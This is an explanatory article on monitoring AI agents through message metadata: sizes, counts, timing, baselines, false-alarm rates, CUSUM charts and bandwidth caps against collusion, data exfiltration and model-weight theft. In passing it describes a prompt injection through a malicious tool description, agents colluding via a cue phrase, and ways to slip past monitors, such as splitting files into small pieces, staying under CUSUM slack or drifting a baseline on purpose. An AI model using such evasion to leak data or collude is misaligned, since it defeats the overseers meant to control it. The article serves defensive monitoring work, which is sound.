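# Anomaly detection on AI agents' communication metadata: volume, timing, entropy and interaction graphs

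## What message metadata is and why a monitor would use it

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that takes actions over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, running code or handing part of its work to another agent. Each of these steps involves messages, meaning anything an agent sends to another agent, a tool or an outside service. Metadata are the facts about a message other than its contents: who sent it, who received it, when it was sent, how large it was and what type it was. Anomaly detection on metadata means describing normal traffic statistically and looking for messages, or groups of messages, that do not fit.

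Network defenders have used this approach since long before agents existed. *Protocol Metadata Anomaly Detection*, an entry in D3FEND, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, describes the procedure for ordinary computer networks. A program collects facts such as source, destination, size, duration and the time between a request and its answer, groups the records that share characteristics, and raises an alert when some differ significantly from the rest. With agents, the monitor (the person, organisation or program that observes the traffic and raises alarms) mainly looks for agents that secretly coordinate with each other (collusion) and data that ends up where it should not be (exfiltration).

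### Four messages about the weather

Suppose a user asks a planning agent about the weather in New York. The planner passes the question to a worker agent, the worker calls a weather tool, the tool returns a result and the worker reports back. A log of the task could look like this, with one column per message:

| Field | Kind | 1. Request | 2. Tool call | 3. Tool result | 4. Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
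| Time | metadata | 10:00:00.0 | 10:00:02.1 | 10:00:02.4 | 10:00:04.0 |
| Sender | metadata | planner | worker | weather server | worker |
| Recipient | metadata | worker | weather server | worker | planner |
| Type | metadata | task | tools/call | result | task reply |
| Tool name | metadata | – | get_weather | – | – |
| Call ID | metadata | – | 2 | 2 | – |
| Size (bytes) | metadata | 42 | 114 | 188 | 30 |
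| Body | content | "What is the weather in New York right now?" | location: New York | "Current weather in New York: Temperature: 72°F, Conditions: Partly cloudy" | "It is 72°F and partly cloudy." |

The times and the two agents are made up. The tool call and its result follow an example in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Their sizes are for the compact text of that example, excluding a block of client details that every real request must include.

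A language model queries a weather service through a tool call. It writes a structured request with a function's name and arguments, and the software around the model executes the request and returns the result. A common format for these calls is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. The planner and the worker may communicate through a different standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), which began at Google. The Agentic AI Foundation summarizes A2A as four objects: a card that describes an agent, a task with an identifier and a state, a message, and an artifact, which is the task's output. The identifiers and states are metadata, while the text inside the messages and artifacts is content.

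Trace logs are the third ingredient. They store each operation of a task as a "span", an entry with a start, an end and labelled fields, so that an engineer can later follow the task step by step. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises these logs, separates metadata from content in nearly the same way as the table above. Under its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, software should record the tool's name, the call's identifier and the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), but should leave out arguments, results and chat messages unless someone turns on their recording. The conventions still have "development" status, so products may differ.

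### Fields that sit near the line

Some of the labels in the table are arguable, including the one for the tool name. MCP and OpenTelemetry both treat the tool name as something an operator may see, yet an onlooker can get a fair idea of the job from `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, a sample name in the MCP specification. The tool name still belongs with the metadata, mostly because the tool's developer fixed it in advance, so an agent can choose among the available names but cannot write its own text into the field.

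File names are worse, because people put clients' names and diagnoses in them, and an agent with permission to create files can put anything there. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) request to read a file carries an address such as `file:///projects/myapp/config.json`. *Streamable HTTP*, the part of the MCP specification on web traffic, requires the sender to copy that whole address into a header, one of the labelled lines that precede the body of a web request. A file name is therefore content in a metadata field, and a cautious monitor would keep only the folder or the file type.

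Developers can also change what counts as metadata. MCP lets them mark tool arguments to be copied into headers. In the specification's example, a database tool exposes a query's region, `us-west1`, in a header and leaves the query in the body. Nothing technical prevents a developer from marking the query too; there is only a recommendation against exposing passwords, keys and personal data this way.

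A program can also compute metadata from the text. One example is a hash, a short fingerprint that is the same whenever the text is the same. With a good hash function, nobody can run the calculation backwards. A monitor that stores hashes of arguments can therefore detect that forty agents sent exactly the same thing without learning what it was. This protection fails when there are few possible texts. If the argument is a city name, anyone with a list of city names can hash them all and see which one matches the stored hash. Mixing a secret key into the calculation stops anyone without the key from doing this.

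Entropy, the average information per symbol in bits, is derived from a message's content. A program must process the message's bytes to calculate it, although no person reads them and the program keeps only a single number. The program needs the unencrypted bytes, because good encryption makes any message look random. Token counts are also derived from content, because a program must split up the text to count them, but engineers routinely log them.

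Metadata fields differ in whether computing them requires the plain text and in how much of the text someone could recover from the stored value. Size can be computed without the plain text and reveals little of it, although sizes and times together can reveal more about a task than one might expect. Entropy requires the plain text but reveals very little of it, while a file name may reveal everything.

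### What the network, a gateway and the platform's log can see

Most agent traffic crosses networks under TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses. TLS hides both the headers and the body of a web request. A network sensor can therefore record only which machines exchanged data, when, for how long and roughly how much. For the weather task, it would record one short connection at 10:00:02, with a few hundred bytes in each direction plus encryption overhead. It could not distinguish a tool call from other web requests. If the planner and the worker run on the same machine, it would also miss messages 1 and 4.

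*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a study of how a company might find agents that its staff run without approval, lists further gaps. The destination may sit behind a content-delivery network, whose servers many unrelated sites share, or a relay with an innocuous name. The sensor cannot identify which program opened the connection, and it misses laptops outside the office and models that run locally. MCP adds another gap because a tool server can run as a subprocess on the agent's machine, in which case the call never touches the network.

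Their own detector runs on the employee's computer and reads no message content. They tested it on 12 synthetic agents, 3 other AI components and 9 harmless workloads, with five repetitions on one workstation. They also included "behavioural twins", programs identical to the agents except that they talked to a service with no AI behind it. Two simple rules based only on the behaviour of processes and connections flagged every twin. The detector, which also used the identity of the remote service, flagged none of them and found every agent in most runs. The test is too small to rank detectors, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge, but it suggests that knowing the recipient's identity helps a great deal and that a monitor can easily lose that information. For providers behind a shared content-delivery network, the name stayed in the machine's cache for only one to five minutes, and about one scan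 in three caught an agent that connected intermittently.

A gateway is a server through which an organisation deliberately routes its agents' requests. It ends the encrypted connection from the agent and opens a new one to the destination, so it holds the plain text in between. Before the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a gateway had to parse the entire body to learn even the tool's name, and the proposal that led to the change described this as a problem. Senders must now copy the method and the tool name into headers. InfoQ's *MCP Goes Stateless* (2026) points out that a gateway can route, throttle and meter agent traffic without opening the body. The gateway still has to decrypt the traffic, because the headers travel inside TLS, so leaving the body unread is a policy that its operator can reverse at any time.

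A malicious sender can also falsify a header, for example by writing `get_weather` there and naming another tool in the body. MCP requires every server that processes the body to compare the two and reject a mismatch. A gateway that never opens the body leaves this check to the receiving server, so the mismatch goes unchecked if that server is colluding with the sender.

The July release also abolished sessions, so monitors lost the identifier that had linked an agent's successive calls. A tool that needs continuity now returns a reference, such as a shopping basket number, and the agent sends it back as an ordinary argument. Arguments are part of a message's content, so a gateway that does not read them has to link calls by credentials or network addresses instead.

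The log of the agent platform, the software that runs the agents, is the most detailed record because the platform writes its entries before encryption. All four weather messages can appear in it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and identifier, the conversation, the model and the server's address. But the log can be incomplete. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add by hand any tool calls that automatic logging misses, and not all developers will. If an agent writes a script and starts it from a command line, the log may show only that command and none of the connections the script opens. The network sensor would record those connections. Comparing the two records can therefore reveal a connection with no matching entry in the platform's log, which deserves a look even if its size and timing are ordinary.

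### Why not simply read the messages?

Volume is the most obvious reason. Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits, which says nothing exact about message counts but does give an idea of the scale. Storage also grows faster than one might think. A language model receives the history of the conversation again at each step, and OpenTelemetry's optional field for model input holds that whole history. Take an agent that adds 1,000 tokens at each of 100 steps. Its final history is 100,000 tokens long, but a log that stores the input at every step holds 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) tokens, about 5 million. The metadata for the same run is 100 short records. (Metadata is not free either; MITRE D3FEND warns that collecting it across an enterprise can yield large data sets.)

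Confidentiality matters at least as much. Agents handle medical letters, contracts and source code, and a monitor that reads everything is one more place this material can leak from. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing storage cost, regulation and the need for separate access rules. For production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern, it recommends storing the content elsewhere and keeping only a reference in the log. The people monitoring the metadata then don't need access to the text, and someone else can decide when to open it.

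Sometimes a monitor can see only metadata. A network operator without the keys cannot read TLS traffic. When agents belong to different organisations, each organisation can see only part of what happens. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's description, A2A assumes that the other agent is opaque. Its partner gets a card, a task identifier and the task's states, but not the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Two companies that would never exchange transcripts might still agree to compare message counts and times, though this is a guess about what their lawyers would accept.

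A program that counts bytes also avoids a security weakness of language-model monitors, which can follow instructions hidden in the text they read.

### Exfiltration and collusion

Exfiltration is the movement of data to somewhere it isn't allowed to go. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, gives the example of a malicious MCP server that looks legitimate to the agent but hides instructions in its tool descriptions. In the weather task, the description of `get_weather` might instruct the model to paste a configuration file after the city name, "for calibration". If the worker complies, even without intending harm, the sender, recipient and tool name of message 2 stay the same, but a 3,000-byte file increases the message's size from 114 bytes to more than 3,100.

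Collusion is secret coordination by several agents toward an end that their overseers would not accept. For example, one agent might write code and another review it, with both scoring well when a change goes through. If the reviewer approves changes unchecked whenever the writer ends a comment with a certain phrase, the two are colluding, and those changes go unreviewed. Chu ranks collusion among the severely under-studied threats, so there are few recorded cases on which to test a new detector.

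Exfiltration requires moving more data than collusion does. The 3,000 bytes must leave in one piece or in many, even if compression shrinks them first. The reviewer's cue is a single bit, carried by a comment that the writer would have sent anyway. Size is therefore a good first signal for exfiltration but a poor one for collusion. To detect collusion, a monitor has to look for side effects, such as reviews of long changes that come back within two seconds.

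## What makes traffic anomalous: baselines, thresholds and false alarms

A two-second code review is suspicious only if reviewing that much code normally takes longer. Detecting this requires a baseline, a statistical description of normal traffic for an agent, a role or a whole system. An anomaly is an observation that departs from a stated baseline. The baseline must be stated because the same message can be anomalous against one baseline and ordinary against another. A usable baseline specifies whose traffic it describes, which features and period it covers, and how large a departure counts as an anomaly.

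### Anomalous, rare, new and harmful

Traffic is anomalous when it departs from a baseline, whether or not it is rare, new or harmful. If an accounting agent sends a large file to the tax office once a year, the transfer is rare but fits a baseline that covers several years. If a worker agent receives a forecast tool this morning and calls it hundreds of times by noon, the calls are new, but they fit a baseline of size and pace if they resemble the agent's other calls. An agent that has copied a customer list to an outside address every night since before the monitor was installed is doing harm, but tonight's copy fits the baseline because the baseline includes the earlier copies. By contrast, if a software update adds 40 bytes to every message, all of them depart from last month's baseline, even though they are neither rare nor harmful and, after a few weeks, no longer new.

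Vaccaro's *Detection of Anomalous Computer Session Activity*, an early paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines anomalies as events inconsistent with routine operation, which may point to an intruder, a serious human error or misuse by a legitimate user. After a detector flags such an event, someone still has to find the cause.

Anomalies also differ in how much traffic a monitor must examine to detect them. A 2009 survey by Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar distinguishes three kinds. A point anomaly is unusual by itself, like a weather request of 3,114 bytes among requests of about 114. A contextual anomaly is unusual only in its context. For example, a backup agent's 20-megabyte upload is routine at two in the morning but odd at two in the afternoon. A collective anomaly is a group of messages that are unusual together, though each is ordinary alone. An agent could cut a 3,000-byte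 file into 60 pieces of 50 bytes and attach each piece to the city name in a separate request. Each request would look like a question about a place with a long name, but 60 of them in an hour would be unusual.

A detector that scores messages one at a time can catch the first case. It needs separate baselines for day and night to catch the upload, and it has to score groups of messages to catch the 60 requests.

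### From user profiles to network flows

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), Dorothy Denning proposed that break-ins and misuse would show up as abnormal use of a system. Her model builds a profile of how each user or program normally uses files, commands and other resources, then compares new activity with that profile. The profile could be, for example, a mean and standard deviation, or a table of how often one type of event follows another. *NADIR*, by Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues at Los Alamos, describes a system that summarised the activity of each user and of the whole network in weekly profiles, then checked them against rules written by security experts.

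Later systems moved from users' sessions to network flows. A flow record summarises one exchange between two machines, giving their addresses and ports, the protocol, and statistics such as bytes and duration. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shift to encryption, privacy rules and the speed of modern networks, which make it hard to inspect contents. According to the paper, many detectors judge each flow on its own, which means they look for point anomalies, but real attacks are often collective anomalies, with evidence scattered over many flows and machines across minutes or days.

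The research has influenced practice less than its volume would suggest. For *Machine Learning in Intrusion Detection*, Husák, Manoj and Kumar (2024) searched GitHub for detectors that use machine learning and found mostly scripts for training and testing models on stored datasets. The vast majority could not process live traffic. Commercial products do use machine learning to find anomalies, but the paper notes that their makers disclose little about the methods.

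Security teams still rely on hand-written rules that describe known attacks. Unlike an anomaly score, a rule that fires also identifies the attack. Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025) studied the rules of a commercial security operations centre, separating those that helped to find incidents from those that mainly produced noise. *How It's Made* (2026) examined how engineers write and tune such rules. *SoK: Reshaping Research on Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) argues that researchers have misunderstood the job, since some evaluate detectors without running anything in a network, even a synthetic one, and many overlook that security staff work through high-level reports rather than individual samples flagged by a classifier.

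### Turning a message into a score

The simplest score measures how far a value lies from the middle of the baseline, in units of the usual spread. For example, suppose ​nine weather requests have sizes of 110, 111, 112, 113, 114, 115, 117, 119 and 940 bytes. The last is harmless: a user accidentally pasted a paragraph instead of a city. An ordinary z-score subtracts the mean (206) and divides by the standard deviation (275). A new request of 600 bytes, nearly 500 of them stolen data, scores only 1.4, too low to prompt an investigation, because the one accident has inflated both the mean and the standard deviation.

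A robust z-score replaces the two with quantities that a few extreme values can hardly move:

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the values from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. Here the median is 114 and the MAD is 3, so the 600-byte request scores (600 − 114) / 4.45, or about 109. The MAD is zero whenever more than half the values are identical, which can easily happen when software fills in messages from a template. The monitor then needs a minimum spread set by hand.

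Single features miss odd combinations. A two-second approval is normal for a one-line change, and long changes are normal too, but a long change with a two-second approval is strange. The isolation forest, which Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, handles several features at once. The program picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value of it, and repeats this on each part until every observation is alone. It builds many such trees from small samples. An observation in a crowded region takes many cuts to separate, while the strange approval may need only two, one at "longer than 400 lines" and one at "faster than ten seconds". The score is

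s = 2^(−h / c)

where h is the average number of cuts for this observation and c is the number one would expect for a sample of that size. For samples of 256, c is about 10.2. An observation that takes 10.2 cuts on average scores 0.5, and one that takes 4 scores about 0.76. The score doesn't indicate which feature was responsible, so an analyst has to work that out separately.

### Setting the threshold

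A score triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold. A common threshold for robust z-scores is 3.5, which would flag about one harmless message in 2,000 if message sizes followed a bell curve. The lengths of place names don't follow one, so a harmless question about the Welsh village of Llanfairpwllgwyngyllgogerychwyrndrobwllllantysiliogogogoch, whose name has 58 letters, produces a 164-byte request with a score of 11.

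Denning's paper avoided assuming a bell curve by using Chebyshev's inequality, under which at most 1/d² of any set of values can lie more than d standard deviations from the mean. At four standard deviations the bound is 6.25%, or 62,500 messages in a million. The real figure is usually far lower, but it can't be calculated from the inequality.

Conformal calibration measures the rate on real traffic instead. The monitor sets aside n messages that it knows to be harmless and did not use to build the baseline, and scores them all. For a new message it then computes

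p = (1 + number of set-aside messages that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

and raises an alarm if p is at or below a chosen level. Suppose the monitor has 9,999 clean messages and accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it is willing to flag one harmless message in a thousand. It raises an alarm when at most nine clean messages score as high as the new one, which is the same as putting the threshold near the top 0.1% of clean scores. With 500 clean messages the smallest possible p is 1/501, or about 0.2%, so no message could ever trigger an alarm at the 0.1% level. The monitor would need at least 999.

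The method works with any score, including a poor one, and keeps the average false positive rate at or below the chosen level if new harmless messages come from the same source as the clean ones. That condition is easy to break. A hundred messages from one task resemble each other and carry much less information than a hundred from different tasks, so it is safer to sample whole tasks. The guarantee also applies only to the average across all agents. If research agents send 1% of all messages, a detector could flag a tenth of what they send, flag nothing else, and still meet its 0.1% target. Separate thresholds for each role fix this but require more clean data. Calibration does not guarantee how many harmful messages the detector will catch, and if some of the "clean" messages were harmful, the threshold may be too high.

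To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two harmful messages score 0.9 and 0.4 and four harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the harmful message scores higher in seven of the eight possible harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. With a threshold of 0.5, this detector would catch one of the two harmful messages and flag one of the four harmless ones.

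The AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones that nobody could afford to use. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.99. At a false positive rate of 0.1% the detector catches about 58% of harmful messages. At 0.001% it catches about 16%. (These figures assume an honest test; Spanos and Kantzavelou (2026), in *Evaluating ML-based Intrusion Detection Systems*, call the field's near-perfect results an illusion.)

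### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents send 1,000,000 messages a day and 10 of them are harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful messages and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones (999,990 × 0.001), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 84 hours a day, the work of ten or eleven people.

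In general, if a share b of messages is harmful, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

share of alarms that are real = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

When b is tiny, the share of alarms that are true depends mostly on f. In this example, a perfect detection rate would add only one true alarm a day. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.001% would leave 9 true alarms and 10 false ones, few enough for one person to review in a morning. Adding detectors makes the problem worse, since twenty of them at 0.1% each could together flag up to 2% of harmless traffic.

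*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With perfect detection and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, 66% of alarms are real. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that only to 58%, whereas raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. It is less certain how many false alarms people will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

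One way to reduce false alarms is to score whole tasks instead of single messages. Suppose the million messages belong to 10,000 tasks of 100 messages each, and the 10 harmful messages are in 10 different tasks. A task-level detector with the same rates would raise 9 true alarms and about 10 false ones. But the detector must achieve those rates on whole tasks. If the monitor simply flags every task that contains a flagged message, the 0.1% false-alarm rate per message becomes 9.5% per task, and about 950 harmless tasks set off an alarm.

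A monitor can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Slips, the open-source prototype that Husák and colleagues consider the most mature, raises an alert only once enough evidence has accumulated. Waiting suits collusion that goes on for weeks but suits exfiltration poorly, because the data may be gone after the first message.

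### Sommer and Paxson's objections

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why anomaly detection was so popular in research but so rarely used in practice. One reason they gave is that unusual traffic isn't necessarily bad. A detector flags traffic that departs from the baseline, but the operator needs to know whether it breaks a rule or does damage, which often depends on local policy. If a coding agent contacts a new file-sharing service, one company may regard this as normal work and another as a leak, even though the traffic statistics are the same.

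They also objected that normal traffic is far more varied than people assume. Even within one network, the volume, the length of connections and the mix of applications can swing widely over seconds or hours for harmless reasons. If a baseline is wide enough to include those swings, attacks can fall within it too, but narrowing it produces constant false alarms.

Sommer and Paxson themselves thought the method workable for narrow, well-understood targets. They advised researchers to begin with a specific threat and to know why a given feature should reveal it. Finding file contents in calls to tools that take a city name, for example, is much easier than finding "suspicious traffic". They also observed that traffic is steadier when added up over longer periods. More recent work gives the detector context, such as the order of events or the network of who contacts whom. El Mahdaouy and colleagues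 conclude from their survey that this can help when an attack leaves a measurable pattern in time or in relationships, though the size of the gain depends heavily on how strict the test is.

All of this reduces the number of unusual events that someone has to interpret, but it doesn't show which of them are bad. Sommer and Paxson also complained about the lack of good data, and *Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) still describes scarcity as a major obstacle, although researchers have published many new datasets.

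The diversity objection probably applies less to some agents than to people. An agent with a single weather tool has a narrow range of normal behaviour, and its operator knows what that range should be. But a general coding agent can install packages, search the web and start other agents, so its normal traffic may vary more than an office worker's.

### Baselines that expire and agents without a past

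Any baseline goes out of date as normal traffic changes, a process known as drift. In *SmartVille*, Cevallos Moreno, Rizzardi and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the research for treating detection as a one-off exercise on stored data. How often to retrain a detector remains unclear even for ordinary networks. Husák and colleagues could only guess at an interval between a month and a year, because they knew of no long-term measurements.

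Normal agent traffic can change within an afternoon. If someone edits the worker's instructions so that each request also names a unit and a number of days, a typical request might grow from 114 to 150 bytes. Against the old baseline, that is a robust z-score of 8, and every message would set off an alarm. A new model may write longer requests or call tools in a different order, and a new role can also change the recipients. Protocol updates can change traffic too. When the Model Context Protocol abolished sessions and added headers in July 2026, traffic changed for servers and clients that adopted the new version, regardless of how the agents behaved.

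*Online framework for intrusion detection systems with explainable concept drift detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that detects drift without labelled examples and adapts the detector using few labels. Noticing that traffic has changed is easier than working out why, since a change could come from a new prompt or from a compromised agent. A monitor that adds every change to its baseline will add harmful ones too, including those an agent makes on purpose to shift its baseline.

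Agent operators have an advantage over network defenders because they usually know when they changed a prompt or a model. They can keep a separate baseline for each combination of role, model version and prompt version, and start a new one at each change. However, separate baselines require more data. Five roles, three models and four prompts make 60 combinations. A false positive rate of 0.1% requires 999 clean messages for each combination, or almost 60,000 in total, and many of these become useless at the next update.

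A new agent has no history to build a baseline from. Husák and colleagues mention the same difficulty for networks that are not yet running and so have no background traffic. With agents the problem can be permanent, since a planner may start a helper that sends 40 messages and then disappears. One substitute, described in a patent that MITRE D3FEND summarises, is to group machines that behave alike and compare each machine with its group's baseline instead of its own past. For agents, the group could be all helpers with the same role, model and tools, and the operator could collect the first baseline in a test environment before any of them handle real data.

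Comparing agents with their group works only if most of the group is well behaved. Forty helpers that run the same model on the same instructions may all respond to a malicious tool description in the same way, and if the monitor compares only their current traffic with each other's, the median helper is a compromised one. A baseline from before the change would still reveal the shift, so it is worth keeping as well.

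## Message volume and size

Volume is the easiest signal to compare with a baseline, because even a network sensor that cannot decrypt traffic records roughly how many bytes pass. A monitor can compute the quantities below for each agent over each interval, such as an hour. The example shows the worker agent from the weather task, first operating normally and then with a stolen 3,000-byte file pasted into the tool call.

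| Quantity | Definition | Normal task | With stolen file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message count | messages the agent sends | 2 | 2 |
| Bytes out | total size of those messages | 144 | 3,144 |
| Bytes in | total size of the messages it receives | 230 | 230 |
| Outbound/inbound ratio | bytes out ÷ bytes in | 0.63 | 13.7 |
| Size distribution | how the sizes of sent messages spread | 30 and 114 | 30 and 3,114 |
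| Total per destination | bytes sent to each recipient | weather server 114, planner 30 | weather server 3,114, planner 30 |

The message count doesn't reveal this theft, but it would rise if the agent sent the file in 60 pieces. A monitor should store the median and a high percentile of message size as well as the average, because a single huge message can distort the average.

The normal ratio of data sent to data received depends on the destination. An agent sends a search tool far less than it gets back. It sends a language model far more than the model returns, because it resends the conversation history at every step. In the earlier example of a 100-step task, the last request carries 100,000 tokens and the reply at most 1,000. A ratio of 100 is ordinary for a model provider but alarming for a search engine, so the monitor needs a separate ratio for each destination.

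Totals per destination matter most when many senders each contribute a little. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of a model. For a 1 TB model, that is 100 MB per server, which could pass for an ordinary day's traffic. A monitor would have to add up the servers' traffic to notice the leak, and if the data went to many different accounts, even the totals per destination could look normal.

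### Why message counts come in bursts

The usual starting point for counts is the Poisson model, in which messages arrive independently at a steady average rate. The variance then equals the mean, so if an agent averages 100 messages an hour, its hourly count has a standard deviation of 10.

Agents don't send messages independently, because one task triggers a series of them. If tasks arrive according to a Poisson model, at an average of five an hour, and each produces exactly 20 messages, the mean is 100 messages an hour and the standard deviation is 20 × √5, or about 45. About one hour in 15 has nine or more tasks, and so at least 180 messages. A Poisson model fitted to the messages would predict fewer than one such hour in a million years. Real tasks also vary in length, which widens the spread.

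A common replacement is the negative binomial model, which has a second parameter, r, for the extra spread:

variance = mean + mean² / r

With a mean of 100 and a variance of 2,000, r is about 5.3, and the probability of at least 180 messages in an hour is between 5% and 6%, close to the true 7%. If the platform's log identifies tasks, modeling the number of tasks and the number of messages per task separately is simpler. The monitor can then distinguish a busy morning from a single task that sends 2,000 messages. For agents that are idle for long stretches, the model also needs a separate estimate of how often they are active, because hours with no messages would otherwise distort the fit.

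Byte totals vary at least as much as counts. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that the load on servers running a language model varies so widely that a theft of the model's weights could go unnoticed among the normal fluctuations. This is true even though the servers do only one job, which ought to make their behaviour predictable.

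### Harmless spikes

Much of the extra volume that a monitor sees will have an innocent cause, and the different quantities often indicate which:

- When a service fails, agents retry. The count rises, but the messages have the same size and recipient as before, and the answers are short error notices.
- An agent stuck in a loop looks similar, except that the tool answers normally and the calls may go on for hours.
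- As a conversation's history grows, bytes out to the model provider rise at every step while the count stays steady.
- A new task can raise everything at once and add new destinations, but it should coincide with a request in the platform's log.

None of these patterns proves that the traffic is harmless. An agent sending out a file in equal pieces would also produce many messages of the same size to one recipient. Comparing message hashes would help distinguish this from retries, because a retry repeats the same text while the pieces of a file differ.

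Separate baselines for each role remove many of these alarms. Suppose backup agents upload 20 MB an hour with a standard deviation of 4 MB, while weather workers send 10 KB with a standard deviation of 2 KB. A 22 MB upload is half a standard deviation above normal for a backup agent. With a single baseline for all agents, either that upload would look enormous or the backup agents would widen the baseline so much that a weather worker could send a megabyte unnoticed. The monitor can also adjust for the work done, such as by comparing the 80th step of a task only with other 80th steps, so that a long history no longer counts as unusual.

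Adjusting volume for an agent's role can make leaks harder to detect. One stolen megabyte raises a backup agent's hourly volume by only a quarter of a standard deviation, so agents with heavy normal traffic can hide a leak most easily. The operator, not the agents, should therefore assign the roles, and should also keep the unadjusted totals.

### Adding up small excesses with CUSUM

A threshold on single hours misses a leak that adds a little to every hour. The cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954, catches such leaks by adding up the excesses. For each hour, the monitor calculates the volume's ordinary z-score, z, and then updates a running sum C:

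C = max(0, previous C + z − k)

Subtracting the slack k every hour keeps ordinary fluctuations from accumulating, and the floor at zero keeps quiet hours from offsetting later increases. An alarm goes off when C exceeds a limit h. The usual settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5, both in standard deviations.

Suppose an agent normally sends 500 KB an hour with a standard deviation of 100 KB, and from the fourth hour it leaks an extra 100 KB an hour:

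| Hour | KB out | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 570 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 430 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 4 (leak starts) | 620 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 540 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 710 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 590 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| 8 | 490 | −0.1 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 660 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 610 | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| 11 | 570 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| 12 | 630 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 13 | 610 | 1.1 | 5.3 (alarm) |

The alarm comes after ten hours and about a megabyte of stolen data, although no single hour was more than 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. Ten observations is also the textbook average for detecting a shift of one standard deviation. The textbook figures are for a two-sided chart, which keeps a second sum for unusually low volumes because a sudden drop may mean an agent has moved its traffic elsewhere. With no shift, such a chart gives a false alarm about every 465 observations. A plain limit of three standard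 deviations gives one about every 370, according to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, and takes 44 observations on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation.

One false alarm in 465 hours is fine for a single agent, but 200 agents with hourly readings would produce about ten a day. If only increases matter, the monitor can drop the second sum, which roughly halves that number.

The right slack depends on the leak the monitor is meant to catch. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the optimal value as half the target shift, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. A smaller slack suits smaller shifts but reacts slowly to large ones. An agent that keeps its excess below the slack can leak for a long time without triggering an alarm.

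The figures of 10 and 465 assume independent observations that follow a bell curve. Agent traffic satisfies neither condition, since a long task can span several hours and large values are more common than a bell curve allows. Both departures usually make false alarms more frequent. It is safer to run the chart over several weeks of clean traffic and raise h until the number of false alarms is tolerable. Bursts also make the chart less sensitive. In the earlier example of five tasks an hour, a shift of one standard deviation is 45 extra messages an hour, compared with 10 under the Poisson model.

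### Model weights and bandwidth caps

At 100 KB an hour, stealing the weights of a 1 TB model (the numbers that make up the trained model) would take more than 1,100 years, so a thief must move data much faster. Those transfers are harder for a monitor to detect because a large provider's servers already send out hundreds of gigabytes a day.

A bandwidth cap gets around this by limiting the total, whatever the traffic contains. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, state the principle: if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. The time a theft needs is

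days = model size / (daily cap × share of the traffic that carries stolen data)

For a 1 TB model this gives:

| Daily cap | All traffic stolen | One tenth stolen | 0.5% stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB | 1 day | 10 days | 200 days |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 1,000 days | 20,000 days |

The first column is the worst case, and customers would notice it because they would get no answers. But Brown and colleagues found that weights can be compressed well below their usual size, so a cap would delay a thief by fewer days than the table suggests.

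Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 proposal by Ryan Greenblatt, explains why a low cap on uploads might be practical. Language models read many more tokens than they write, and their inputs, intermediate reasoning and rejected drafts can all stay inside the data centre. Greenblatt proposed putting several independent meters on the outgoing cable and using a cable physically too slow to carry the model's weights out quickly. He estimated about a 25% chance that such limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network, and about a 60% chance that they would be at least a useful line of defence. He stressed that he was not a security expert.

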